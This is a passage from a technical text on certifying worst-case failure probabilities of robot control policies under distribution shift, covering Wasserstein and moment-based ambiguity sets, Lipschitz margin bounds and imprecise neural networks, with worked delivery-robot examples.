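Blanchet and Murthy extend the result to any centre, including P₀ itself, and to environments that are whole paths through time, such as the disturbances over a 60-second run. They reduce the search over distributions to a search over one number:

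worst-case failure probability = the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0, of λθ + the average of max{0, 1 − λ · dist(X)}, with X drawn from P₀.

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance, so moving an environment into failure is worthwhile only if the distance is less than 1/λ. In the example the best λ is 2.5. The first term is then 0.125 and the second is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/10 = 0.225, so the total is again 35%. If the distribution of distances has no jump at 1/λ for the best λ, the worst-case failure probability also equals the probability under P₀ that an environment lies within 1/λ of failure. Using the ambiguity set is then equivalent to enlarging the failure region by that distance and testing under P₀.

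The 35% describes a ball around ten sampled environments, so it is not yet a certificate. For it to be one, the radius would also have to cover the sampling error, and the number of runs this takes grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe an environment. The bound derived below instead centres the ball on P₀ and handles the sampling error separately.

### Nobody knows how far away the nearest failure is

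The exact formula requires dist(x) for every environment. In the planning problems that Chen and colleagues study, linear inequalities define the safe set, so the distance to its edge has a simple formula. There is no such formula for a delivery robot with a neural-network policy. The tester can run the policy in environment x and see whether it passes, but finding the distance to the nearest failure would require searching every environment around x.

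This difficulty is general. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) note in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* that finding the worst nearby scenario has a simple solution only in special cases. Their method replaces the maximum with a smoothed average over random nearby scenarios, which makes it possible to optimise decisions on traffic networks and spanning trees. But this average never exceeds the maximum, so a certificate based on it could be too low.

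Falsification has the same weakness. Suppose that for each passing environment in the table, a search finds a failing one, but always at twice the distance of the nearest. The greedy calculation then gives 27.5% instead of 35%. It understates the worst case because the search overestimates how far an environment must move before the policy fails. A search that finds no failure near some environment may also have missed one. Curcio and colleagues note that, in general, conclusions from such searches depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the possibilities.

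Every failure the search found is real, at least in the simulator, so some distribution in the ball reaches a failure rate of 27.5%. This refutes a claimed upper bound of 20% for the ball, but the worst-case rate could still be higher than 27.5%.

This kind of search can also improve a policy during training. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) used a neural network to compress each environment, an image or a three-dimensional object, into a short list of numbers, and defined a Wasserstein ball in the space of those lists. A second network predicted from a list how poorly the policy would perform. They adjusted the numbers to worsen the predicted performance, generated environments from the adjusted numbers, such as mugs with smaller openings, and added these to the training set.

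In grasping tests on a real arm with 40 common objects, three policies trained this way succeeded 95% to 97.5% of the time. Three policies trained with randomly generated objects succeeded 90% of the time, and three trained without extra objects succeeded 82.5% to 85% of the time. The method produced better policies, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on their failures. It searches for harder environments by increasing a predicted cost, and the paper's worst-case bound applies to that prediction rather than to the actual cost in the simulator or on the real arm.

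### A bound that uses the margins

A certificate needs a distance to failure that errs on the low side. Start with any distance r > 0 and any distribution Q in the ball. By the definition of the Wasserstein distance, we can pair each nominal environment X with a deployment environment Y so that they are at most θ apart on average. If the policy fails in Y, one of two things must be true. Either X was already within r of a failure, or the pair is more than r apart. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average θ exceeds r with probability at most θ/r. Therefore

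p(Q) ≤ P₀(dist(X) ≤ r) + θ/r.

Setting λ = 1/r in Blanchet and Murthy's formula gives the same bound. It is looser than the exact answer. For the ten environments in the table, the best r is just below 0.4 and gives 30% + 12.5% = 42.5%, compared with the exact 35%.

The margin replaces the unknown distance. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between environments. If a run in environment x has margin m, then reaching a failure means losing all of m, and the nearest failure is at least m/L away. Any environment within r of failure must therefore have a margin of at most Lr, which gives

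p(Q) ≤ P₀(margin ≤ Lr) + θ/r.

The first term is an ordinary failure probability for a stricter specification that requires a margin above Lr instead of above zero, so the binomial bound applies directly. The second term can be calculated with arithmetic.

Suppose the delivery robot's margin changes by at most 1.5 cm when friction changes by 0.1. Then L = 0.15 metres per unit of friction. With r = 0.5, the threshold Lr is 7.5 cm, so a run passes only if the robot stops within 2.5 cm of the centre of its dock and stays more than 7.5 cm away from every person. If all 299 runs pass, the first term is at most 1% with 95% confidence. For θ = 0.01, the second term is 0.01/0.5 = 2%. The certificate is therefore 3%, and it covers every distribution in the ball at once. The ball includes a building where friction has dropped from 0.50 to 0.49 on every floor, and a building where 2% of the floors have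 lost all 0.50 of their friction. The second term allows for failures on those 2% of floors.

The tester has to fix r before looking at the margins, or divide β among the values of r to be tried. A larger r reduces θ/r but requires wider margins. For this robot, the docking score can never exceed 10 cm, and the threshold Lr has to stay below that, so r has to stay below 0.67. At θ = 0.01, θ/r is then above 1.5%, and this method cannot certify a failure probability below that, however many perfect runs the robot completes. Giving each condition its own Lipschitz constant may help, since the nearest failure must violate at least one condition. If docking accuracy hardly depends on friction, its constant is small, and the 10 cm ceiling restricts r less.

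The bound can also be tight, as it is for the hospital with the wet floors. Suppose dry floors have a friction coefficient of 0.50 and wet ones 0.20, and the robot fails only at 0.20 or below. Floors are wet in one simulated run out of a thousand and in one hospital run out of ten, so the hospital's distance from the simulator is 0.099 × 0.30 = 0.0297. With that radius, and r just below 0.30, the bound is 0.1% + 9.9% = 10%, exactly the robot's failure rate in the hospital. A tester who had only the 299 clean runs would have to use 1% instead of 0.1% and would get 10.9%, the same bound as from total variation.

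This agreement arises because θ/r is the largest share of environments that can move further than r, and the bound counts them all as failures, as a total variation set would. Lowering the nominal failure rate towards zero does not reduce θ/r. To get a lower certificate, the tester must justify a smaller θ or show that the policy passes by a larger margin.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a different kind of ambiguity set, with one parameter for small local changes and another for large global ones. If every environment may move by up to 0.5 and a further 2% may change in any way, the argument above yields the same 3% for the robot. This set is larger than the Wasserstein ball, and its two parameters may be easier to defend to a hospital than an average distance of 0.01.

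Another option is to penalise long moves more heavily by using a higher-order Wasserstein distance. Gao and Kleywegt prove their results for every order from 1 upwards. Order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, which changes the second term to (θ/r)². At θ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, that term is 0.04% instead of 2%. As with the higher-order Rényi divergences, the smaller term requires a stronger assumption. If 2% of the floors lose 0.50 of friction, the root-mean-square change is 0.07, far above the limit of 0.01, so the building is outside the set.

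### Average cost and a penalty that depends on the controller

Some specifications concern an average, such as the mean time to reach the dock, instead of a pass or a fail. The Wasserstein bound is then simpler. If the cost has Lipschitz constant L, two environments a distance d apart differ in cost by at most Ld. Averaging over the pairs gives

average cost under Q ≤ average cost under P₀ + Lθ.

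If the docking time changes by at most 3 seconds when friction changes by 0.1, then L = 30, and a radius of 0.01 adds 0.3 seconds to the mean. The formula doesn't work for pass/fail outcomes because their cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region and so has no Lipschitz constant. The failure bound therefore needed the margin and the extra distance r.

The penalty depends on the policy because L does. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses this dependence to design controllers. It contrasts its penalty with earlier work based on divergences, where the allowance for shift was the same for every controller. Under a Wasserstein penalty, a controller that reacts more strongly to disturbances incurs a larger penalty for the same radius.

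Their theorem belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a controller drawn at random from a learned distribution. The designer fixes a prior distribution over controllers before seeing any data, observes n independent disturbance sequences, and then chooses a new distribution over controllers. With probability at least 1 − β over the data, and for every such choice at once,

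average worst-case cost ≤ average of (cost on the data + L(K)θ) + √(2 · S · (KL + log(n/β)) / (n − 1)),

where K is the controller, the averages run over the new distribution, S is the average of σ(K)², and KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the prior. The square root accounts for sampling error and for how far the designer moved away from the prior. It shrinks as n grows. The term L(K)θ accounts for the shift and stays.

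The theorem makes two main assumptions about the cost. The cost must be Lipschitz in the disturbances, with a constant L(K) for each controller K. Under the nominal distribution, it must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a bell curve of width σ(K). Many earlier PAC-Bayes results require the cost to have an upper limit, but this theorem does not.

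For linear systems, Herceg and Antunes can calculate L(K) exactly. A fixed matrix M, which depends on the controller, turns the disturbance sequence into the weighted record of states and control inputs, and the cost is the length of that record as a vector. The operator norm of M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector, is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant. σ(K) is the same norm scaled by the spread of the disturbances, so reducing the norm tightens two parts of the bound at once.

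The experiment tested the method on a double integrator, a standard model of a mass pushed along a line, over ten time steps. The training disturbances were random with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 22 components, and the ball's radius was 0.08. The mean of the disturbances was then shifted, with the new distribution still inside the ball. The ordinary bound, which makes no allowance for shift, fell below the actual cost for every size of training set, while the robust bound stayed above it. The robust controller also had a lower cost than the ordinary one on the shifted data.

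The robust bound held, as the theorem guarantees, because the shift was designed to stay inside the radius. It is more informative that the ordinary bound failed, because the shift was not extreme. A typical disturbance sequence in this example has a length of about 0.09, so a radius of 0.08 allows the mean of every component to move by about 0.85 standard deviations.

This result is not a certificate for the delivery robot, because it bounds an average cost rather than a failure probability and averages over randomly drawn controllers, while the robot has one fixed policy. The robot is also not a linear system, so its L cannot be computed from a matrix.

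### Finding a Lipschitz constant, and contacts that have none

The margin bound depends on L being large enough. Running the policy in many pairs of environments and taking the steepest observed change in margin gives an estimate of L that is never above the true constant and usually below it. If L is too small, the calculated distance to failure is too large and the certificate is too low, which is the same error as in falsification.

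More data does not turn this estimate into an upper bound. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, because the constant is a supremum over the whole space. Sampling can give a lower confidence bound. The paper suggests loosening the confidence level so that this bound exceeds the true constant more often, but that does not guarantee any particular probability of exceeding it. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) reports the same drawback in a standard estimation rule, whose estimates reach the true constant only in the limit of infinite data.

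The alternative is to derive L from the system's design. For the policy alone, *L2C2* (2022) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, although cruder upper bounds are available. Ren and Majumdar, for example, bounded the constant of their small cost predictor by multiplying the norms of its two weight matrices. Engineers can also train a policy to have a low constant. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) describes earlier humanoid controllers trained this way, mainly to stop oscillation.

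A smooth policy doesn't guarantee a smooth margin. A policy's smoothness constant limits how quickly its actions change with its observations, but the certificate requires a limit on how quickly the margin of a whole run changes with the floor. Small deviations can grow over the run. If each of the robot's 600 decisions amplified a deviation by just 1%, the deviation would be about 390 times as large by the end of the minute.

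*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025), which studies legged robots that must avoid collisions under varying physics, shows how strict a condition this build-up can require. It proves that a policy's safety value is Lipschitz in the environment if γ(1 + L_f) < 1, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the robot's motion under the policy over one time step and γ is a discount factor that gives later moments less weight. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the condition holds only if L_f is below about 0.01. The paper interprets the condition as requiring the policy to already be robust to the environment.

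Contact is worse because it can make the constant L infinite. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) observes that common methods for learning a robot's dynamics assume continuous motion, and so make unrealistic predictions about impacts and objects that stick and then slip. Suppose the delivery robot just clears the corner of a parked trolley and docks with a margin of 8 cm. With the trolley 1 mm further out, the robot clips it, spins and stalls 40 cm short of the dock, for a margin of −30 cm. The margin changes by 38 cm over 1 mm, so L is at least 380 metres per metre. The threshold Lr then stays within the 10 cm ceiling on the margin only if r is below about a quarter of a millimetre. If the margin jumps at a single trolley position, no finite L exists.

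*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) names grazing contacts as a known case in which the Lipschitz constant in its theory may be undefined, and adds that this has not been a substantial limitation in practice. That is reasonable for training, since the policy can improve even where the theory fails, but a certificate is valid only where its theory holds. If a tiny change in the environment can drop the margin from 8 cm to −30 cm, then a run with a margin of 8 cm can't be used to bound the margin in nearby environments.

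Changing the specification can sometimes restore the bound. If touching the trolley counts as a failure and the margin includes the clearance to every object, the margin shrinks steadily to zero as the robot gets closer to clipping the trolley. What happens after contact no longer matters, because the derivation needs the Lipschitz condition only down to a margin of zero. However, harmless bumps then count as failures, and the change doesn't help with an arm that has to grasp things or a robot that walks, since those tasks require contact. The margin can also jump without any contact if a tiny difference in position determines whether the policy passes a pedestrian on the left or the right.

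The same problem affects guarantees other than failure certificates. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a simulator and the real system over the entire state space, and that guarantee also depends on Lipschitz constants. Some assumption about smoothness is hard to avoid when a finite number of tests has to cover untested environments.

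### The units decide the answer

A radius of 0.05 has no meaning until the tester defines how to measure distance. If the friction scale in the ten-environment example changes so that every distance halves, and θ stays at 0.05, the worst case rises from 35% to 46%. Halving θ as well would keep the worst case at 35%, so for a single quantity such as friction, it is enough for the certificate to state the scale.

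Choosing a distance is harder when environments differ in several ways, because the theory doesn't determine how to weight one kind of difference against another. For example, suppose the distance between two environments is the difference in their friction coefficients plus the number of metres a trolley has moved. Moving the trolley one metre then counts as much as changing the friction coefficient by 1, which is more than the difference between a dry floor and ice.

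The rate also affects L. Suppose the robot's margin changes by up to 0.15 metres per unit of friction and by up to one metre per metre of trolley movement, ignoring the jumps that occur when the robot clips a trolley. With equal weights, L must cover the larger of these, so L = 1. At r = 0.5 the margin would then have to exceed 50 cm, which the 10 cm ceiling rules out. Weighting trolley movement 6.7 times as heavily brings L back to 0.15 and restores the 3% certificate, but only by shrinking the ball in the direction where the robot is most fragile. With θ = 0.01, the trolleys can then move by an average of only 1.5 mm, so a hospital where staff park trolleys 10 cm further out than in the simulator lies far outside the ball.

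At one extreme, any two different environments are a distance of 1 apart, so the distance doesn't reflect how much they differ. Gao and Kleywegt note that the Wasserstein distance then becomes total variation. The ten environments now give 10% + 5% = 15% at θ = 0.05. This is lower than 35% only because the smallest change now counts as a distance of 1, the same as the largest.

Blanchet and Murthy's theorem doesn't require the transport cost from x to y to equal the cost from y to x, so a tester who expects real floors to be more slippery than simulated ones can assign a lower cost to decreasing friction than to increasing it.

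Ren and Majumdar learned the distance between environments from data. They limited the Lipschitz constant of their cost predictor, so two environments with very different predicted costs had to lie far apart. A large ball therefore contained more changes that mattered to the task, such as an object's shape, than changes that didn't, such as its colour. When they removed the limit, performance fell on all seven sets of handwritten digits used as backdrops in their pendulum task. A learned distance suits training well, but it is harder to interpret in certification, because a radius of 0.01 in a compressed space doesn't correspond to anything measurable on a hospital floor.

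## Sets defined by means and variances

A facilities manager may know the mean and spread of friction on a hospital's floors without having kept the measurements. A *moment set* turns such summary figures into an ambiguity set. It contains every distribution Q of the environment X with a stated mean μ and a stated covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each environment variable and how each pair varies together:

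U = { Q : X has mean μ and covariance Σ under Q }.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls this set a Chebyshev ambiguity set and traces its use to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The set has no centre or radius and need not contain P₀.

In the hospital example, one floor in ten is wet (friction 0.20, where the robot starts to fail) and the rest are dry (0.50). The manager reports only a mean friction of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so failure begins three standard deviations below the mean. If friction followed a normal distribution, the robot would fail in 0.13% of runs. It actually fails in 10%, which is exactly the worst case over the moment set.

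### Why three standard deviations allow 10%

Let k be the number of standard deviations between the mean and the point where failure begins. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives

worst-case failure probability = 1/(1 + k²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, prove it in a few lines. Let Z measure how far a run lies from the mean in the direction of failure, in standard deviations. Then Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the robot fails when Z ≥ k. Now consider the quantity

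((1 + kZ)/(1 + k²))².

It is a square, so it is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every failing run. The failure probability is therefore at most the average of this square, which is (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)² = 1/(1 + k²).

A distribution reaches the bound only if the square equals 1 in every failing run and 0 in every other. Z must then equal k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and −1/k otherwise. For k = 3, a tenth of the floors have friction three standard deviations below the mean, and the rest have friction a third of a standard deviation above it. With the manager's figures, these are friction coefficients of 0.20 and 0.50, which match the hospital's actual distribution.

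Under m moment constraints, a worst-case distribution needs no more than m + 2 separate points (*Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables*, 2024). *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* calls the resulting bounds overly conservative because these distributions have so few points. That criticism is fair for a quantity that varies smoothly, such as walking speed, but weaker for one with only two values, such as whether a building's floors are dry or wet.

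### The bound applied to margins

A tester who doesn't know which environments cause failures can apply the inequality to the margin instead. If the margin has a mean of 6 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, then k = 3 and the bound is again 10%. In the worst case, the margin is zero, which counts as failure, in a tenth of the runs and 6.7 cm in the others. A 1% certificate requires k = √99, or almost 10, so with the same mean the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.6 cm. A 0.1% certificate requires a k of almost 32.

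Replacing every negative margin with zero before computing the mean and variance tightens the bound and keeps it valid. Otherwise, a stall with a margin of −30 cm inflates the variance, even though it counts the same as any other failure. The 10 cm ceiling on the docking score can also help. A failing run scores at least 10 cm below it, so by Markov's inequality a mean margin of 9.5 cm limits the failure rate to at most 5%, whatever the variance.

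The mean and variance must be those of the margin in deployment. Suppose the margin is always 8 cm on dry floors and, after this replacement, zero on wet ones. In the simulator, where one floor in a thousand is wet, the mean is 7.99 cm and the standard deviation is 0.25 cm, which gives a bound of 0.1%. In the hospital, the mean is 7.2 cm and the standard deviation is 2.4 cm, which gives a bound of 10%. A tester who applies moments measured in the simulator to the hospital must assume that they carry over.

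Using one margin for the whole run is also much less conservative than adding a separate bound for each step. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (Wang, Jasour and Williams, 2020) uses the mean and variance of a safety score to bound the chance of a collision at each time step, then adds these bounds over a five-second plan. If the delivery robot's 600 decisions equally shared a total failure limit of 1%, each would have a limit of one in 60,000, and the mean score would have to lie about 245 standard deviations from failure.

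### What a single peak buys

A distribution has a single peak if its density rises to one value and falls away on both sides. For k of at least about 1.3, this assumption multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9:

worst-case failure probability = (4/9) · 1/(1 + k²).

Mercadier and Strobel published the inequality for use in finance in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (2021). Ion and colleagues list it with the bounds for symmetric distributions, which give the following figures.

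| Assumption about the margin | Worst case at three standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance only | 10% | 9.9 |
| Symmetric | 5.6% | 7.1 |
| Single peak | 4.4% | 6.6 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| Normal | 0.13% | 2.3 |

The assumption helps because it rules out a second peak of failures at zero. With a mean of 6 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, the new worst case has 87% of runs at 6.7 cm and the other 13% spread evenly between −3.3 cm and 6.7 cm. A third of that 13% is at or below zero, so 4.4% of runs fail.

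Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, report that adding a related assumption to the known mean and covariance consistently lowered the cost of a power generation schedule with two uncertain wind farms. Forecast errors may well have a single peak, but a robot's margins often won't, because skids and stalls form a cluster well below the successful runs. In the hospital, a tester who assumed a single peak would certify a failure rate of 4.4% for a robot that fails 10% of the time. Looking at the data is a weak check on this assumption, because 299 clean runs contain no failures that could form a second peak.

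Known clusters can tighten the bound instead of invalidating it. Wang and colleagues prove that bounding each component of a mixture separately, then averaging by weight, gives a result at least as tight as bounding the mixture as a whole. Suppose an improved robot has a mean margin of 8 cm on dry floors and 4 cm on wet ones, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on both. If one floor in ten is wet, Cantelli's bound is 4.1% for the pooled margins and 2.0% for the weighted average. To use the second figure, the manager must know how often the floors are wet.

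### Several environment variables

Suppose that heavy loads also make the robot skid, so that it fails when friction minus 0.004 times the load in kilograms is 0.10 or less. The boundary between success and failure is then a straight line, so the mean and variance of this combined score follow from μ and Σ, and Cantelli's bound applies and is still exact. With the hospital's friction figures and loads averaging 20 kg with a standard deviation of 5 kg, the worst-case failure probability is 9.2% if load and friction are uncorrelated. It rises to 12.6% if they are perfectly negatively correlated, so the set has to specify covariances as well as variances.

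Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that, for one linear condition like this, the requirement becomes a convex constraint on the design. The mean must be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations on the safe side, which is again 9.95 for δ = 1%. Standard solvers can then find a design that meets the limit.

A policy can also fail in several ways. If the robot skids when friction is three standard deviations below the mean and stalls on thick carpet when it is three above, adding the two Cantelli bounds gives 20%. The exact worst case is 1/k², or 11%, because no single distribution is the worst for both ends. Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, compute the exact figure for safe regions with any number of flat or quadratic boundaries. Their method generalises the proof of Cantelli's inequality using semidefinite programming, a form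 of convex optimisation over matrices. The program finds a quadratic function of the environment that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the policy fails. The average of such a function is at least the failure probability and depends only on μ and Σ, so it is an upper bound for every distribution in the set. The lowest such bound is the worst case. Goulart (2014) shows that, for a safe region with flat sides, the solution also gives the locations and weights of the points in a worst-case distribution.

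This calculation is exact for a fixed policy with a known failure region. According to Küçükyavuz and Jiang, choosing a design subject to several linear conditions at once is NP-hard in general when the set specifies a covariance. In that case, engineers often divide the allowed failure probability among the conditions and bound each one separately. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this approximation can be poor even with the best possible division.

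Bounding the risk for a safety boundary that is curved can require more information than means and variances. *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures* (2020) points out that if the safety score is quadratic in the uncertain variables, its variance depends on their moments up to order four. The paper also gives a more conservative method that needs only means and covariances. It encloses the elliptical collision region with straight lines, bounds the probability of lying on the collision side of each line, and takes the smallest bound.

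Sometimes the failure region is known only through equations of motion. In *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, Loureiro and Cunis (2026) bound the probability that a system with an uncertain starting state enters an unsafe region within a time limit. They solve a series of increasingly large semidefinite programs. Each program gives a valid upper bound, and under their assumptions the bounds converge to the exact worst case.

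In Loureiro and Cunis's one-variable example, the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.05, and the bound settles at about 31%. Cantelli's inequality gives the same figure by hand, since every permitted starting state above 0.33 leads to the unsafe region, and 0.33 is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. When they simulated one smooth distribution with the same mean and variance, the probability of reaching the unsafe region was only 7.9%.

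Their method requires polynomial equations. For an object in orbit, they replaced the law of gravity with a quadratic approximation whose error grows over long periods, so the bound strictly applies only to the approximation. A delivery robot with a neural-network policy usually has no usable polynomial equations, so the tester can use only the margin.

### Estimated moments and the limits of more data

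Means and variances are usually estimates. Delage and Ye's 2010 version of the set, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* sets out, allows for errors in both. Given an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, it contains every Q with mean m such that

(m − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (m − μ̂) ≤ γ₁, and the average of (X − μ̂)(X − μ̂)ᵀ under Q is at most γ₂Σ̂.

For a single margin, the first condition requires the true mean to be within √γ₁ estimated standard deviations of the estimated mean. The second limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean to γ₂ times the estimated variance. With an estimated mean of 6 cm, an estimated standard deviation of 2 cm, γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.1, the true mean could be as low as 5.8 cm, and the worst-case failure probability rises from 10% to 11.5%.

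Delage and Ye show how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the distribution behind the sample with any desired confidence. Their theorem, as restated in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014), requires a known limit on how far X can lie from its mean. Without one, rare extreme values could account for most of the variance yet never appear in the sample. If the robot stalls with a margin of −30 cm once in a thousand runs, those stalls add about 1.3 cm² to a variance of 4 cm², yet 299 runs will miss them 74% of the time. Replacing negative margins with zero helps here too, because it keeps every margin between 0 and 10 cm. γ₁ and γ₂ allow only for sampling error, so a sample from the simulator needs a further allowance for shift.

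More data can bring γ₁ down towards 0 and γ₂ towards 1, but the set never shrinks to a single distribution. Chen and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback compared with balls around the sample, which can shrink. Suppose the robot's margins in deployment are normally distributed, with a mean three standard deviations above zero. The robot then fails in 0.13% of runs, but the moment certificate stays at 10% even after a million real runs. Counting the failures in those runs would give a bound close to 0.13%. A tester who has the individual results from deployment should therefore use them directly.

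Some expected costs depend on the environment distribution only through its mean and covariance. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) studies linear systems whose cost is quadratic in states and control inputs. When the disturbances have zero mean, the expected cost depends on their distribution only through its covariance, so two distributions with the same covariance give the same expected cost, although they can give very different failure probabilities.

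Moment sets are most useful when the tester can get only summary figures. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses Cantelli's inequality to limit the risk of high costs in reinforcement learning, notes that the first two moments can't give a tighter bound without further assumptions about the distribution. To certify less than 10% for the hospital, the tester needs another fact about the floors from the manager, such as how often they are wet.

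## Imprecise neural networks: building the set during verification

For all the sets so far, the tester specifies the ambiguity set first and then bounds the failure probability over it. Dutta and colleagues search for the set and the bound together. The tester supplies a region of possible starting states, a score for each run and a number λ. The method returns a performance threshold and a family of starting-state distributions. Under every distribution in the family, a run should score at least the threshold with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 95% for λ = 20.

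For the delivery robot, the score would be the margin. A positive threshold would mean that at most 5% of runs violate the specification under any distribution in the family.

### Sampling where the networks disagree

The method trains several small neural networks, f₁ to f_k, to predict a run's score from its starting state x. Together they form an *imprecise neural network*, whose prediction is an interval:

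low(x) = the smallest of f₁(x), …, f_k(x), and high(x) = the largest.

For a single distribution, training minimises the average of

max{y − high(x), 0}² + max{low(x) − y, 0}² + β(high(x) − low(x)),

where y is the actual score. The first two terms penalise scores outside the interval and the third penalises wide intervals. In this section β is the weight of that third term, not the tolerated chance of a misleading test. The loss comes from Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, who used one network with interval-valued weights to flag unreliable parts of reconstructed medical images.

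The algorithm has five steps.

1. Draw starting states from the region, run the policy from each, and train the networks on the scores.
2. Find the state where high(x) − low(x) is largest.
3. Run the policy from new states drawn uniformly from a small box around that state.
4. Add these runs to the data and retrain. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
5. Find the lowest value of low(x) over the explored region and subtract λβ. The result is the threshold.

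Networks with different random initial weights tend to disagree where they have no training data, so step 2 directs sampling towards unexplored states. Gaussian processes, the usual tool for this, scale poorly beyond about ten variables.

Steps 2 and 5 use Sherlock, a verifier that computes the largest and smallest outputs of a neural network over a whole region. It turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program and uses gradients to speed up the search. The problem is NP-complete, but these networks are small. In a 2025 conference talk, Dutta and colleagues reported an average verification time of 1.3 seconds for a pendulum with four state variables and 127 seconds, with a standard deviation of 199 seconds, for a four-legged walker with 29 variables.

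### The family and the theorem

Each sampled region gives a uniform distribution u_j. The family is the contamination set centred on a weighted mixture of these, P̃ = Σ γ_j u_j, with contaminated share ρ (α in the paper).

The 1 − 1/λ guarantee extends an argument that Oala and colleagues gave for one distribution. Raising high(x) slightly everywhere increases the width penalty at rate β and reduces the squared error at a rate of twice the average overshoot, where overshoot is the amount by which a score exceeds high(x). At the minimum the two rates are equal, so the average overshoot is β/2. By Markov's inequality, the overshoot exceeds λβ with probability at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same bound holds for scores below low(x), so a score falls outside the interval padded by λβ at each end with probability at most 1/λ. Checking a performance threshold requires only the lower end, where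 the bound is 1/(2λ), or 2.5% at λ = 20.

Dutta and colleagues replace the average loss with its worst case over two sets. One is the family of starting-state distributions, and the other contains the possible distributions of the score for each starting state. Their theorem then gives, for every starting-state distribution in the family and every score distribution in the second set,

probability that low(x) − λβ ≤ y ≤ high(x) + λβ is at least 1 − 1/λ.

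With β = 0.001 and margins in metres, the padding for the delivery robot is 2 cm. If the lowest value of low(x) is 3 cm, the threshold is 1 cm and the robot meets its specification in at least 95% of runs. A 1% failure limit would require λ = 100 and padding of 10 cm. That equals the robot's highest possible margin, so the tester would have to choose a smaller β.

Dutta and colleagues call λ a confidence parameter, but 1/λ limits future failures, as δ does in a certificate. The theorem includes no probability that the data were misleading, so it doesn't give a certificate in the sense used so far.

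*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* advises readers to check whether an input distribution arises naturally from the problem or was constructed for the verification. Here the algorithm constructs P̃, the centre of the family, from the places where its networks disagreed, and there is no reason to expect a hospital's robots to start from those places in the same proportions. The hospital's distribution belongs to the family only if every group of starting states is at least 1 − ρ times as common at the hospital as under P̃.

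### Ten simulated tasks

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten control tasks, with 4 to 47 state variables each, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The tasks included balancing a pendulum, swimming, and making a humanoid walk. They trained the policies with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method, and scored each run by its average reward per time step. Each imprecise network consisted of three networks, each with two layers of 50 units. They started with 200 samples and added 200 in each of 20 rounds, for about 4,200 training runs per task.

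They then drew 20,000 starting states uniformly from the whole region and counted how many runs scored above the threshold. The share was at least 99.1% for every task at β = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, compared with a target of 95%. The lowest share was for the humanoid at β = 0.01.

The threshold depended heavily on β. For the single pendulum, it was 0.98 at β = 0.001 and 0.80 at β = 0.01. Adding back the padding (0.02 and 0.20) gives a minimum of 1.00 for the lower network in both cases, so the padding accounts for the whole difference. At β = 0.0001, the padding was only 0.002, but the threshold fell to 0.64 because that minimum had dropped. The theorem doesn't indicate which β will give the highest threshold.

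### Comparison with conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction sets its interval widths from a model's errors on held-out runs. Its guarantee requires the test runs to come from the same distribution as the held-out runs. Robust conformal prediction widens the intervals so that the guarantee also holds for distributions within a stated distance of that one. The next table gives the share of scores inside each method's interval and its width at β = 0.001, with test states drawn uniformly from the whole region. The robust column uses the larger of the two allowances for distribution shift that Dutta and colleagues showed in their talk.

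| Task (state variables) | Ordinary conformal | Robust conformal | Imprecise networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (4) | 100%, width 0.0012 | 99%, width 0.0012 | 100%, width 0.042 |
| Reacher (8) | 91%, width 0.033 | 99%, width 0.042 | 100%, width 0.085 |
| Swimmer (10) | 92%, width 0.0028 | 98%, width 0.0090 | 100%, width 0.050 |
| Hopper (12) | 97%, width 2.9 | 99%, width 3.3 | 100%, width 2.5 |
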